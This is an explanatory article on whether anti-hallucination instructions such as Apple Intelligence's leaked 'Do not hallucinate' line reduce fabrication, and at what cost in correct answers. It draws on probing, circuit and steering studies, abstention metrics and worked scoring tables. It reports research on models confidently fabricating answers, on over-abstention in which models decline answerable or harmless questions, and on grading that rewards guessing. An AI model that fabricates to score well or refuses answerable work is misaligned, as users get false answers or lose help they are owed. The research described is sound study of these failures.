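# Does telling a language model not to hallucinate reduce fabrication, and what does it cost in correct answers?

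## What are people asking for when they tell a model not to hallucinate?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is wrong. They cite papers that don't exist, and their summaries include details that appear nowhere in the original documents. This is commonly called hallucination. One simple countermeasure is an anti-hallucination instruction, a line such as "do not hallucinate" or "say you don't know if you are unsure", which developers who build products on language models often include in the model's instructions.

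In August 2024 a Reddit user found what appeared to be the instructions behind several features of Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI software, in files on a computer running a test version of macOS 15.1. Simon Willison (2024), in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*, copied out the instructions for drafting replies to e-mail. The model receives a message, a rough reply and a few questions with their answers, and must turn them into a natural reply of at most 50 words. The instructions end: "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information."

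Apple's wording amused people, and many doubted that it would work. A commenter under MacRumors' *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts Discovered in macOS Beta* (2024) raised the main objection, that a model cannot tell whether it is hallucinating. heise's *AI: File discoveries allow insight into Apple Intelligence prompts* reported similar doubts among experts. Others defended the instruction. One reaction collected in the mjtsai blog post *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts* was that the line won't stop hallucination but is worth including if it improves a meaningful share of results. Yoav Goldberg (2024) argued in *Is telling a model to "not hallucinate" absurd?* that suitable training could teach a model to follow it.

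Apple did not rely on the instruction alone. In a companion prompt that MacRumors printed, the model pulls questions out of the incoming mail and the user picks the answers, which Apple says reduces hallucination. By the time the model drafts the reply, the user has already supplied some of the facts it might otherwise invent.

If the instruction works, it works through the same mechanism as everything else in the prompt. A model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again until the answer ends. In the notation of Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to an input $x$ has the probability

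$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. The input $x$ holds everything the model receives: the user's question, any document that comes with it, and the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. Apple's two sentences are part of $x$. They can shift the probabilities, for instance by making "I don't know" a likelier opening than a guessed name. By themselves they add no step in which anything checks the finished answer.

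The probabilities come from training on huge amounts of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a model can learn spelling and grammar from patterns in that text, but no pattern will give it a stranger's birthday. It can therefore write a correctly formatted date that is wrong. When the researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, all three gave wrong answers instead of declining. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund.

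### False, or merely unsupported

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source the model should have used. A fabrication is a hallucination in which the model invents content, such as a citation, or an answer that isn't in the text it was given. The three readings of PGGB are fabrications. A model can also hallucinate by distorting information it has. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that summarizes a news article and writes that a company's revenue exceeded expectations, when the article reported that it missed them.

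The definition contains an "or" because people apply two standards. Faithfulness is agreement with the text the model was working from, whether or not that text is true. Factuality is agreement with the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If someone asks where the Games took place according to the document, the faithful answer is "Mars", even though the true location was Paris.

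True but unfaithful statements also turn up in ordinary use. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), human annotators checked one system's summaries of news articles and found 26.9% faithful and a further 7.8% unfaithful but factually correct. The system is old, and the rates for current models will differ.

Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means. According to Liu and colleagues, the word first described machine translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence, then summaries with unsupported details, and only later factual error in general. In their example, a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when a user asks where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination, while someone who studies general question answering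 might not. Bang and colleagues would use the word only for conflicts with the input or with the training data. By their definition, a model whose training data end in 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating when it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Games. This distinction matters less to a developer writing a prompt than to someone diagnosing the model, because the developer's users get a false answer either way.

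Liu and colleagues argue that judging whether a model has hallucinated requires a reference (the source text, a database, the world) and a rule for which reference takes priority when they conflict. The phrase "do not hallucinate" specifies neither. Suppose Apple's mail assistant drafts a reply agreeing to meet at a café and adds the café's correct street address, which isn't in the mail. The model has obeyed the instruction if the reference is the world, but not if it is the mail.

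### Four requests in one phrase

The phrase also leaves open what the model should do when it can't meet the standard. It can mean at least four different things, which can call for different answers to the same question. Suppose a customer sends the model a shop's notice and asks when the shop closes. The notice gives an opening time of nine and a working day of eight hours, but a newer web page in the model's training data gives a closing time of six.

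- Be accurate: six, if the web page is right.
- Use only this text: five, worked out from the notice.
- Infer nothing: the notice contains no closing time, so the model should reply that it isn't mentioned.
- Decline if unsure: possibly "I don't know", since the evidence conflicts. It depends on how unsure is unsure enough.

Longer anti-hallucination instructions usually include several of these at once. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) describes such instructions as frequent in commercial systems and tests one on questions about a long story. The standard prompt instructed the model to look for each answer in the story and, if the story did not state it outright, to give the most logical answer that followed from the text. The anti-hallucination prompt kept those instructions and added a fixed reply, "Not mentioned in the text or story", for anything neither stated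 nor implied. It then prohibited assumptions, inference beyond the text and hallucination, and ended with "Don't make it up."

A difference in results between those two prompts reflects the effect of all the changes together. It could come from the ban on inference, the plea at the end, or just the permission to decline, which the standard prompt didn't give. The instructions also conflict, since one line calls for inferences that follow from the text and a later one forbids inference "beyond the text". The model has to decide where the boundary lies, and it will give fewer correct answers if it interprets the ban cautiously.

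*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a method on factual questions with no supplied text. The method asks the model for a confidence score, states the points for each outcome (in the main version, plus 1 for a correct answer, minus 1 for a wrong one and plus 0.4 for "I don't know") and adds five principles about truthfulness and evidence. The paper compared this with a much plainer request to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. Neither is the same as telling a model "do not hallucinate".

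Most of the experimental evidence concerns packages of requests or explicit permission to decline, and seldom the bare phrase that Apple used. A good result for a detailed set of rules is therefore weak evidence about "do not hallucinate" on its own, and a bad result does not prove that the bare phrase does harm.

Even a clear request does not guarantee that a model will comply. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model for one author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. This was a single question, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

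### Counting what a model gets right, gets wrong and leaves out

Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge or evidence. Some authors use the word more broadly. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), includes refusals of harmful requests, which are a separate matter. Declining is right when a question is unanswerable, meaning that it has no correct answer or none in the supplied text, because any answer would be wrong. When a question is answerable, the model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline needlessly.

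There are therefore four possible outcomes: a correct answer, a wrong answer, a correct abstention and a false abstention. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) sorts responses to multiple-choice questions the same way. A false abstention is easy to spot when the supplied text contains the answer. It's harder to spot when the model answers from memory, because the abstention is false only if the model would have been right. Whenever the model declines, Zong and colleagues make it give its best guess anyway and check whether the guess is correct.

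The example below uses made-up results for a test of 100 questions about a supplied text, which contains the answers to 80 of them.

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Correct abstentions | False abstentions | Answer coverage | Error rate among answers | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 72 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 28% | 90% |
| Declines sometimes | 64 | 6 | 16 | 14 | 70% | 9% | 80% |
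| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0% | none to count | 0% |

Answer coverage is the share of questions the model answers instead of declining. The error rate among answers is the share of those answers that are wrong. Recall is the share of the 80 available correct answers that the model gives. The model that always declines never fabricates anything, but it is useless because it gives no correct answers.

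Real models can come close to that bottom row. When Zong and colleagues told Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, to reply "I don't know" when uncertain, it answered 0.2% of their questions.

More often the trade is partial. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Wrong answers fell by about two thirds and correct ones hardly at all, which is a good bargain. But the error rate among answers works out at 54% for the newer model, against 76% for o4-mini, so a user who did get an answer from the newer model was still more likely than not to get a wrong one. (These are two different models, so the comparison does not measure the effect of a prompt.)

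The hallucination rate can also fall without any of the model's decisions improving. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, note that this happens when answers are withheld at random. If half the answers from the model in the top row of the table were withheld this way, wrong answers would drop from 28 to about 14 and correct ones from 72 to about 36, leaving the error rate among the remaining answers unchanged.

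The error rate among answers is also incomplete, because it ignores how many questions the model answers. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of 100 questions, the first model gives about 5 correct answers and the second gives 72. The second might do just as well as the first if it kept only the 5% of answers it was most confident in. An error rate should therefore be reported together with the share of questions answered.

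*AbstentionBench* (2025) reports the recall of abstention, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. This measures almost the opposite of the recall of correct answers, since a model that always declines to answer scores 100% on the first and zero on the second.

Summaries and long answers also need a measure of content coverage, the share of relevant facts they include, because a model can leave facts out without declining to answer. A test of faithfulness alone does not measure coverage. *MEMOIR* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, prints a prompt for checking a digest against its source notes and labels it "a hallucination check, not a completeness check". A digest of one correct sentence would pass this check. *HaluMem* (2025), which tests similar memory systems, scores invented memories separately from the share of important facts the system stored,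 with half credit for partial ones.

Agnimo and colleagues score long answers with a related measure from HalluLens. A language model splits each answer into atomic claims, which are short statements that a grader can check one at a time. Precision is the share of those claims that the reference evidence supports, and a second figure compares the number of supported claims with a fixed quota of 32. An answer with eight claims, all supported, has a precision of 100% and fills a quarter of the quota. The quota only approximates content coverage, because every supported claim counts towards it, whether or not the reader needed that claim.

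## Can a model tell when it is about to make something up?

The commenter who objected to Apple's wording assumed that a model cannot tell when it is hallucinating. Goldberg had a similar gut reaction, then changed his mind. He argued that a model can follow an instruction if it meets two conditions. First, it must have an internal signal that varies with the relevant behaviour and can affect its output. For "don't hallucinate", that signal would indicate that the model is improvising an answer instead of retrieving one. Second, the model must connect the instruction with that signal, so that the instruction changes its output when the signal is present.

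Goldberg thought the connection would be easy to create. After a model's main training, developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Some of these could contain the words "don't hallucinate", along with a preferred answer and a worse one. He guessed that the makers of strong recent models had already done this because the term is so prominent, but he had no direct evidence. A practitioner who replied to the post said that the instruction helps "up to a point", and more easily with larger models, but gave no measurements.

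Goldberg also described a cruder way training could make the phrase work. The software usually picks each token partly at random, so a model that gives the right name a probability of 70% will still produce a wrong one fairly often. Fine-tuning could teach the model to put more probability on its top choice whenever the instruction is present. This would help only when the model has already learned the right answer.

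Another commenter argued that asking a language model to fabricate less is misguided because the model is a "wholly syntactic" system. In this view, it handles symbols only by their form, and rearranging symbols cannot reveal which of the worlds they might describe is the real one.

Following an instruction not to hallucinate doesn't require a model to check its answers against the world, which it cannot do when it has only its training and its prompt. A famous footballer's birthday appears many times in the training text, and a stranger's birthday never appears. If the model processes the two questions differently, it can use that difference to decline the one about the stranger. The instruction is less likely to help with falsehoods that the training text repeats, because a model may process a popular myth exactly as it processes a fact.

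### Reading a model's internal state

Whether the difference exists is a question researchers can test. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read one piece of information from that list. To build one, researchers collect hidden states $h$ from several hundred questions that they have already labelled as answerable or unanswerable. They then fit a weight for each number, so that the score

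$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

is positive for unanswerable questions and negative for answerable ones, and test the formula on new questions. The simplicity is deliberate. A complicated formula might work out for itself whether a question is answerable, but a weighted sum can succeed only if the hidden state already contains the information in an accessible form.

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, built probes for three models of the time. Each question came with a passage that either contained the answer or was merely on a similar topic. The probes could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions even when the prompt gave no hint that some had no answer, and even though the models often then invented an answer. A probe fitted on one dataset also worked on the others, so it had probably not just picked up a quirk of that dataset.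 The candidate answers that the software ranked below its final answer often included a reply that the question was unanswerable.

They also gave the models a hint, telling them what to do if a question had no answer. They scored how well the models detected unanswerable questions with F1, which is high only if a model catches most of these questions and seldom declines the others. On questions that people had typed into Google, the score of Flan-UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters (adjustable weights), rose from 13.8 to 83.9. But on answerable questions, a separate F1 score for how well the answers matched the correct ones fell by an average of 8.3%. Those models are long out of date, and current ones do much better without a hint. Still, the experiment fits Goldberg's argument well, since the models already had the information and the hint made them use it.

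A probe can show that a model's hidden states contain information, but not that the model uses it. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) provides evidence of use. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into many separate directions, some of which correspond to something a person can name. It found directions that indicate whether the model recognizes an entity, such as an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about. Pushing the hidden states one way along these directions made the model refuse questions about entities it recognized. Pushing them the other way made it invent details about unknown entities that it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

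The same paper also has some bearing on Goldberg's second condition. The researchers fitted their tool to a base model, one not yet fine-tuned into a chatbot, but the directions also affected refusals in the chat version. The researchers suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. This fits Goldberg's account, in which the sign comes first and fine-tuning attaches a behaviour to it.

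However, a model can recognize a subject and still be wrong about it. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates hallucinations with no basis in what the model has learned from those that follow a strong but misleading association. Naming Sydney as the capital of Australia because the two names often appear together would be an error of association. The paper found that hidden states during such errors largely overlap with those during correct recall, and that standard detection methods fail on them. The internal signal therefore mostly indicates whether the model is recalling something. An instruction that relies on it could stop a model from inventing a stranger's birthday without stopping it from naming Sydney as the capital.

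### Why a model answers anyway

Models often answer even when their hidden states contain a signal that the answer may be made up. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They mixed answerable questions with questions that had no definitive answer, questions about passages that lacked the answer, and questions that required several documents when one was missing.

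Their analysis starts at the moment before the model writes its first token. At that point the model has given every possible token a raw score, or logit, which the software will convert into a probability. The researchers divided the tokens into two sets. One set contains those that open an abstention, such as the first token of "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and the other contains everything else. They then took the highest score in each set and subtracted:

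$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \text{answering}} z_t(x) \;-\; \max_{t \in \text{abstaining}} z_t(x)$$

where $z_t(x)$ is the score of token $t$ for the input $x$. If this margin is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. If it is negative, the model leans towards abstaining. The sign matched what the models went on to do in 97.6% of cases, so the decision is nearly always visible before the first word.

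In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question. Because probabilities grow exponentially with the scores, its most likely answering token was about 26 times as probable as its most likely abstaining token. An instruction would have to lower the margin by more than 3.25 to make an abstaining token more probable than any answering token.

The margin partly separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, the answerable question has the higher margin about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. But with no warning about hallucination, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. They also leaned towards declining 32% of the answerable ones, so overconfidence doesn't explain all their mistakes.

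To see where the decision comes from, the researchers used the fact that a model builds its final scores by addition. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a sublayer that transforms the information at each token. Every one of these components adds its output to a running total. With a small approximation, the margin is therefore a sum of contributions:

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_{k} v_k(x)$$

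where $v_k(x)$ is the contribution of component $k$ and $\kappa(x)$ collects what is left over. A positive contribution favours answering and a negative one favours abstaining.

Nguyen and colleagues then gave each component an adjustable gate that could pass or block its output. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run they also pushed all the gates open, and in another they pushed them all closed. Gates on unimportant components opened in the first run and closed in the second. The gates that did not follow this pattern identified the components that matter for this decision, about 5% of the total in a typical model.

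The components that favour answering tend to come earlier in the model, and support for answering builds up over roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model ends up abstaining. The components that favour abstaining act mostly after that, and on many unanswerable questions their effect is too small to cancel the support for answering.

The researchers tried to strengthen that correction by multiplying the output of the abstaining components by up to three. The share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but false abstentions rose almost as much, from 32.0% to 41.5%. The study counts every declined answerable question as a false abstention, including those the model would have got wrong. Even multiplying by 1,000 didn't eliminate unsupported answers, whereas doing the same to the answering components nearly eliminated false abstentions.

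A further experiment suggests that models could reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. The researchers trained a small separate program to decide whether to answer, using the individual contributions instead of their sum. It decided correctly 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points better than the models' own margin, and cut false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. It also beat the margin on two sets of questions it hadn't been trained on, for all twelve models in that test. The models therefore contain better information about answerability than they use. An instruction that lowers the margin equally for every question would only exchange fabrications for false abstentions. To do better, it would have to lower the margin mainly where the answer is missing.

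These findings concern only unanswerable questions. The study did not look at wrong answers to answerable questions, which make up much of what people mean by hallucination.

### What a prompt changes

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, measured what happens inside a model when the prompt's wording changes. They used 313 solvable maths problems, from high-school to olympiad level, and 1,102 unsolvable variants that lack necessary information or contain a contradiction.

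In the standard prompt, the researchers told the model to solve the problem step by step. In a second version, they added that it could instead state that the problem was unsolvable, and specified how to write that answer. In a third, they also said that the problem was very likely unsolvable. In the strongest version, which they used only on the unsolvable problems, they also explained what might be wrong with the problem.

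The researchers fitted two probes to each of seven models. The knowledge probe predicts from the hidden states whether the problem is unsolvable. The verdict probe predicts whether the model's response will treat it as unsolvable, as judged by another language model. The two predictions can differ, as they did for a problem that asked for the number of possible licence plates with two different letters, then added that the two letters must be the same. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1170 on the standard prompt. The knowledge probe had classified the problem as unsolvable, while the verdict probe had correctly predicted that the model would treat it as solvable.

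On the unsolvable problems, all seven models abstained more often as the cues became stronger. The researchers then counted how often each probe's reading changed from its reading under the standard prompt. The table gives the results for two of the models.

| Model | Added to the prompt | Only the verdict probe changed | Only the knowledge probe changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | May say "unsolvable" | 34.6% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
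| Gemma-4-31B | Also: "highly likely" unsolvable | 55.2% | 8.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | May say "unsolvable" | 18.9% | 17.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Also: "highly likely" unsolvable | 35.8% | 13.3% | 17.0% |

For Gemma, the cues changed the verdict far more often than the knowledge probe's reading. The other five models followed the same pattern. The exception was Llama with the milder cue, which showed no significant difference between the two probes. Llama's knowledge probe was the least accurate of the seven, so some of the changes in its readings may be noise.

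The verdict probe's movement is unsurprising, since the researchers had fitted it to predict the model's output, which the prompts changed. The knowledge probe's small movement is more informative. It suggests that the prompts didn't make the models much better at detecting flawed problems, but made them more likely to report flaws that their hidden states already reflected.

Abstentions on solvable maths problems stayed low under both cues the researchers tried. This is encouraging, but maths may be an unusually favourable case. A model that works out a solution has good evidence that the problem is solvable, but it has no comparable evidence that a birthday it has just produced is correct.

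The probes also may not capture what drives the output. Xiros and colleagues were able to raise abstention on unsolvable problems in two Qwen models by pushing hidden states along the probes' directions. In Gemma and Llama, the same intervention changed the probes' readings but had no measurable effect on what the models wrote. This suggests that in those two models the probes detect something that accompanies the decision to abstain but may not cause it.

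### Training a model to use the sign

Goldberg's second condition is that training can teach a model to respond correctly to the internal sign. *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models* (Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, 2026) reports a test of something close to this. It used HypoTermInstruct, a training set of questions and answers about real terms and invented ones such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology". The researchers searched for each invented term with three search engines and in a large collection of training text, to check that a model was unlikely to have seen it. The example answers explain the real terms and say that the invented ones don't appear to exist.

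The researchers hoped that training a model on invented terms, which no model has any information about, would teach it to respond to missing knowledge in general. They wanted to avoid teaching it a list of facts it doesn't know, because a model that learns to decline particular questions may learn nothing about other gaps in its knowledge.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, each in a base version and a version already trained to follow instructions. For each of these four models, they drew 100 random training configurations and ran each one twice, once with 68,856 ordinary instruction examples and once with 8,961 of those replaced by examples from HypoTermInstruct. The 800 runs form pairs that differ only in their training data, so the comparison is unusually well controlled.

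After training on invented terms, Gemma's typical score on a test with other invented terms rose by about 25 points in both versions. Llama's rose by only 0.2 points in the base version and 1.2 in the other. On FactScore, which checks the individual claims in longer answers, all four versions improved by between 0.4 and 0.9 points.

Goldberg had wondered why developers don't train models to avoid hallucination all the time, and suspected that it might have side effects. These runs did have some, mostly small. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by about 0.3 points, a statistically significant drop for two of the four versions. Safety scores fell by about 2 points in the base versions. On questions about real terms, the share of responses claiming a lack of information rose by 0.1 to 1.8 points. But fewer responses ignored the term in question, and overall the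 models gave more substantive answers than before.

The researchers also found that probes of the models' internal states could distinguish real from invented terms more accurately in models whose training included invented terms than in those trained on ordinary examples alone, especially in the later layers. The training seems to have made the internal signal clearer as well as teaching the models a new reply. In one test, two models each wrote a short biography of the singer Liam Payne, and both wrongly called him an actor. The model with ordinary training went on to invent an acting career. The one trained on invented terms stopped there but didn't correct the mistake.

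An earlier version of *HypoTermInstruct*, by Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, had the subtitle "Instructing Large Language Models not to Hallucinate", but the instruction it refers to is the training data, not a line in a prompt. The experiment supports the idea that fine-tuning can make a model act on gaps in its knowledge by default. The evidence is less direct for Goldberg's claim, which was about a phrase that a developer can add or leave out. Slobodkin et al. and Xiros et al. showed that the wording of a prompt can change how often a model abstains, but their prompts explicitly allowed it to abstain. Whether "do not hallucinate" has the same effect depends on what each developer put into its training data.

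### Errors that look like knowledge

Even a model that meets both of Goldberg's conditions will miss some errors, because it can give a wrong answer with high certainty to a question it is able to answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B thousands of trivia questions and collected six answers to each. For each model, they kept the questions it got right all six times, then asked them again with a different prompt.

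When new prompts asked for truthful and accurate answers, the models got between 4% and 12% of the questions wrong, depending on the model and the dataset. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when asked for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses.

The experiment shows that a model's ability to give a right answer can depend on wording that has nothing to do with the question, and that a request for accuracy does not prevent this. It doesn't show that asking for truth makes models less truthful. It started from questions the models always got right, so a new prompt could only lose correct answers, and any wrong answers it might have corrected weren't counted. Prompts that imitated an unsure user, or that described a weak student trying to pass a test, produced broadly similar error rates.

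Simhi and colleagues then used more natural prompts to measure how certain the models were when they made these errors. One measure was the probability of the answer's first token. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, the models made between 9% and 43% of the errors with high certainty. The researchers had chosen the cut-off for high certainty to keep that share low, so the figure is not only the result of a loose definition.

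An instruction such as "say you don't know if you are unsure" can do little about these errors, because the model is certain of its wrong answer. When the researchers compared ways of catching high-certainty errors, prompts did worst, including one that had the model reflect on its own answer. Methods that abstain when the model's certainty is low did better. Linear probes did better than either, and improved further when the researchers added more of these errors to the training data. So the models' hidden states contained some information about the errors, even though the models answered confidently.

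### A push that spreads

The opposite failure is abstaining when nothing is wrong. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) produced it with activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's hidden states as it writes. They took the difference between the average hidden states for answerable and unanswerable questions in each of three datasets. Together, the datasets covered missing evidence, unsolvable maths and false premises. They then extracted the direction the three differences shared and used it to steer models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

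The test used answerable questions that the models had previously attempted. With the direction added, they abstained on 78% to 100% of the questions from the three datasets, and on about 90% of trivia questions from a fourth dataset that was not used to find the direction. Adding a random direction of the same strength had little effect.

The researchers also tried 50 conversational openers, where there is nothing to be unsure about. Adding the direction raised abstention from 8–14% to 64–90%. Llama's usual reply to "Hey man, what's up?" was that it was there to help. With the direction added, its reply was that there was no prior conversation or context.

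Some of the abstentions were false statements. One question asked who famously had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. Llama stated that there was no record of any such person, instead of naming Cleopatra or saying that it didn't know. A grader that looks only for abstention would count this as caution, but a user would come away with a false belief.

Steering is a much blunter intervention than a sentence in a prompt, so these percentages don't predict what an instruction would do. They do suggest that the part of a model's internal state that controls abstention is not specific to fabrication. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) found the same with more carefully matched questions, mainly in Qwen3-4B. One kind of pair differed only in whether the question named a real novel or an invented one. Other pairs contrasted clear questions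 with ambiguous ones, and harmless requests with harmful ones. Steering with the direction from any of the three contrasts could change how often the model abstained in the other two. Steering towards abstention also made the model decline more of the questions that it should have answered.

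## Why might fewer fabrications cost correct answers?

Suppose a model gives an answer only when its confidence in that answer is above some threshold. Telling it not to hallucinate would then work by raising the threshold. The model would withhold the answers it is least confident in, and some of those would have been correct. Real models don't follow such a simple rule, but assuming one makes it possible to calculate how many correct answers are lost to caution.

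Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. The model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each of 500 easy questions, a 50% chance on each of 300 harder ones and a 10% chance on each of 200 obscure ones. Its confidence matches those chances.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Answer coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 620 | 380 | 100% | 38% |
| Decline the obscure questions | 600 | 200 | 80% | 25% |
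| Answer only the easy questions | 450 | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Decline half at random | 310 | 190 | 50% | 38% |

Declining the obscure questions avoids 180 errors and loses only 20 correct answers. Declining the harder ones as well avoids another 150 errors but loses 150 correct answers. Avoiding the last 50 errors would mean losing the remaining 450 correct answers. The number of correct answers lost per avoided error rises because the model first declines the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

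### Moving along the curve or getting a better one

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among answers against answer coverage. In the example, the error rate falls from 38% at full coverage to 25% at 80% coverage and 10% at 50%. Raising the required confidence moves the model along this curve, so it makes fewer errors but also answers fewer questions. Declining questions at random doesn't lower the error rate.

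A better curve has a lower error rate at the same coverage. Suppose the model could divide the 300 harder questions into 150 that it has a 90% chance of answering correctly and 150 that it has a 10% chance of answering correctly. It could then answer the 500 easy questions and the better 150, getting 585 right and 65 wrong. Without that ability, it would get 525 right and 125 wrong if it answered 650 questions. The ability lowers the error rate from 19% to 10% at the same coverage.

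Zhang and colleagues show that, at a fixed coverage $c$, a lower error rate can come from only two sources. They write the error rate among answers as

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

where $r_0$ is the error rate when the model answers everything. $G_{\text{ans}}$ measures better answering: it is the number of wrong answers that become correct, minus the number of correct answers that become wrong, divided by the number of answers given. $G_{\text{dis}}$ measures better selection, and is the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong. When the model in the table answers only the easy questions, $G_{\text{ans}}$ is zero and $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 66%, because 330 of the 500 withheld answers would have been wrong. The formula gives 76% minus 66%, which is the 10% in the table.

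An instruction can therefore improve the curve only by making the model's answers more accurate or by helping it choose better which ones to withhold. An instruction that only makes the model more cautious does neither. Better choices are possible in principle, since Nguyen and colleagues found that models contain better information about whether a question is answerable than they use.

Kalai and colleagues used a prompt to move a model a long way in the opposite direction. They gave GPT-5-mini the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first with no guidance about guessing and then with an instruction never to abstain.

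| Prompt for GPT-5-mini | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The model answered another 62% of the questions, but the share it answered correctly rose by only about 6 percentage points. By default, then, it had been withholding roughly ten wrong answers for every correct one, much like a model that declines the obscure questions in the example.

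### How sure is sure enough?

The best point on the curve depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering pays when this is above zero, which means that $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$. Subtracting the common term $-pt$ from both sides leaves $p > t$. So the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $t$. A penalty of 1 point corresponds to a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 points to 75%, and a penalty of 9 points to 90%. (The payoffs announced in I-CALM, described earlier, work out at 70%.)

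The same policies from the example score very differently as the penalty rises:

| Policy | No penalty | 1 point | 3 points | 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 620 | 240 | −520 | −2,800 |
| Decline the obscure questions | 600 | 400 | 0 | −1,200 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 450 | 400 | 300 | 0 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Do not hallucinate" doesn't specify which column applies, so a model that follows it has to use the threshold it learned in training, which may not suit the developer's product.

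The number of correct answers lost to caution also depends on how often the model is wrong to begin with. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tested prompts that make a model list the information a question requires and rate its confidence in each item. The model answers only if its average confidence is at least 0.9. Across eleven models on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, wrong answers fell from 13.1% of questions to 8.9% compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting. But about 69% of the withheld answers would have been right. Correct answers fell by about 8 percentage points, roughly twice the drop in wrong answers, so the method is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a correct one does good.

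The trade-off was much better on a set of open-ended factual questions, where the five models tested were wrong 41% of the time. The same method reduced errors by about 14 percentage points and correct answers by about 3. These figures call for some caution because Şenol reports nearly identical accuracy on TruthfulQA for the small Mistral-7B and the far more capable GPT-5.5.

### Grading that rewards guessing

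Many tests of language models use the scoring in the "no penalty" column, with one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any answer with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 preprint from OpenAI, compares this to an exam in which students lose nothing by guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* is a later revision of the preprint for *Nature*.

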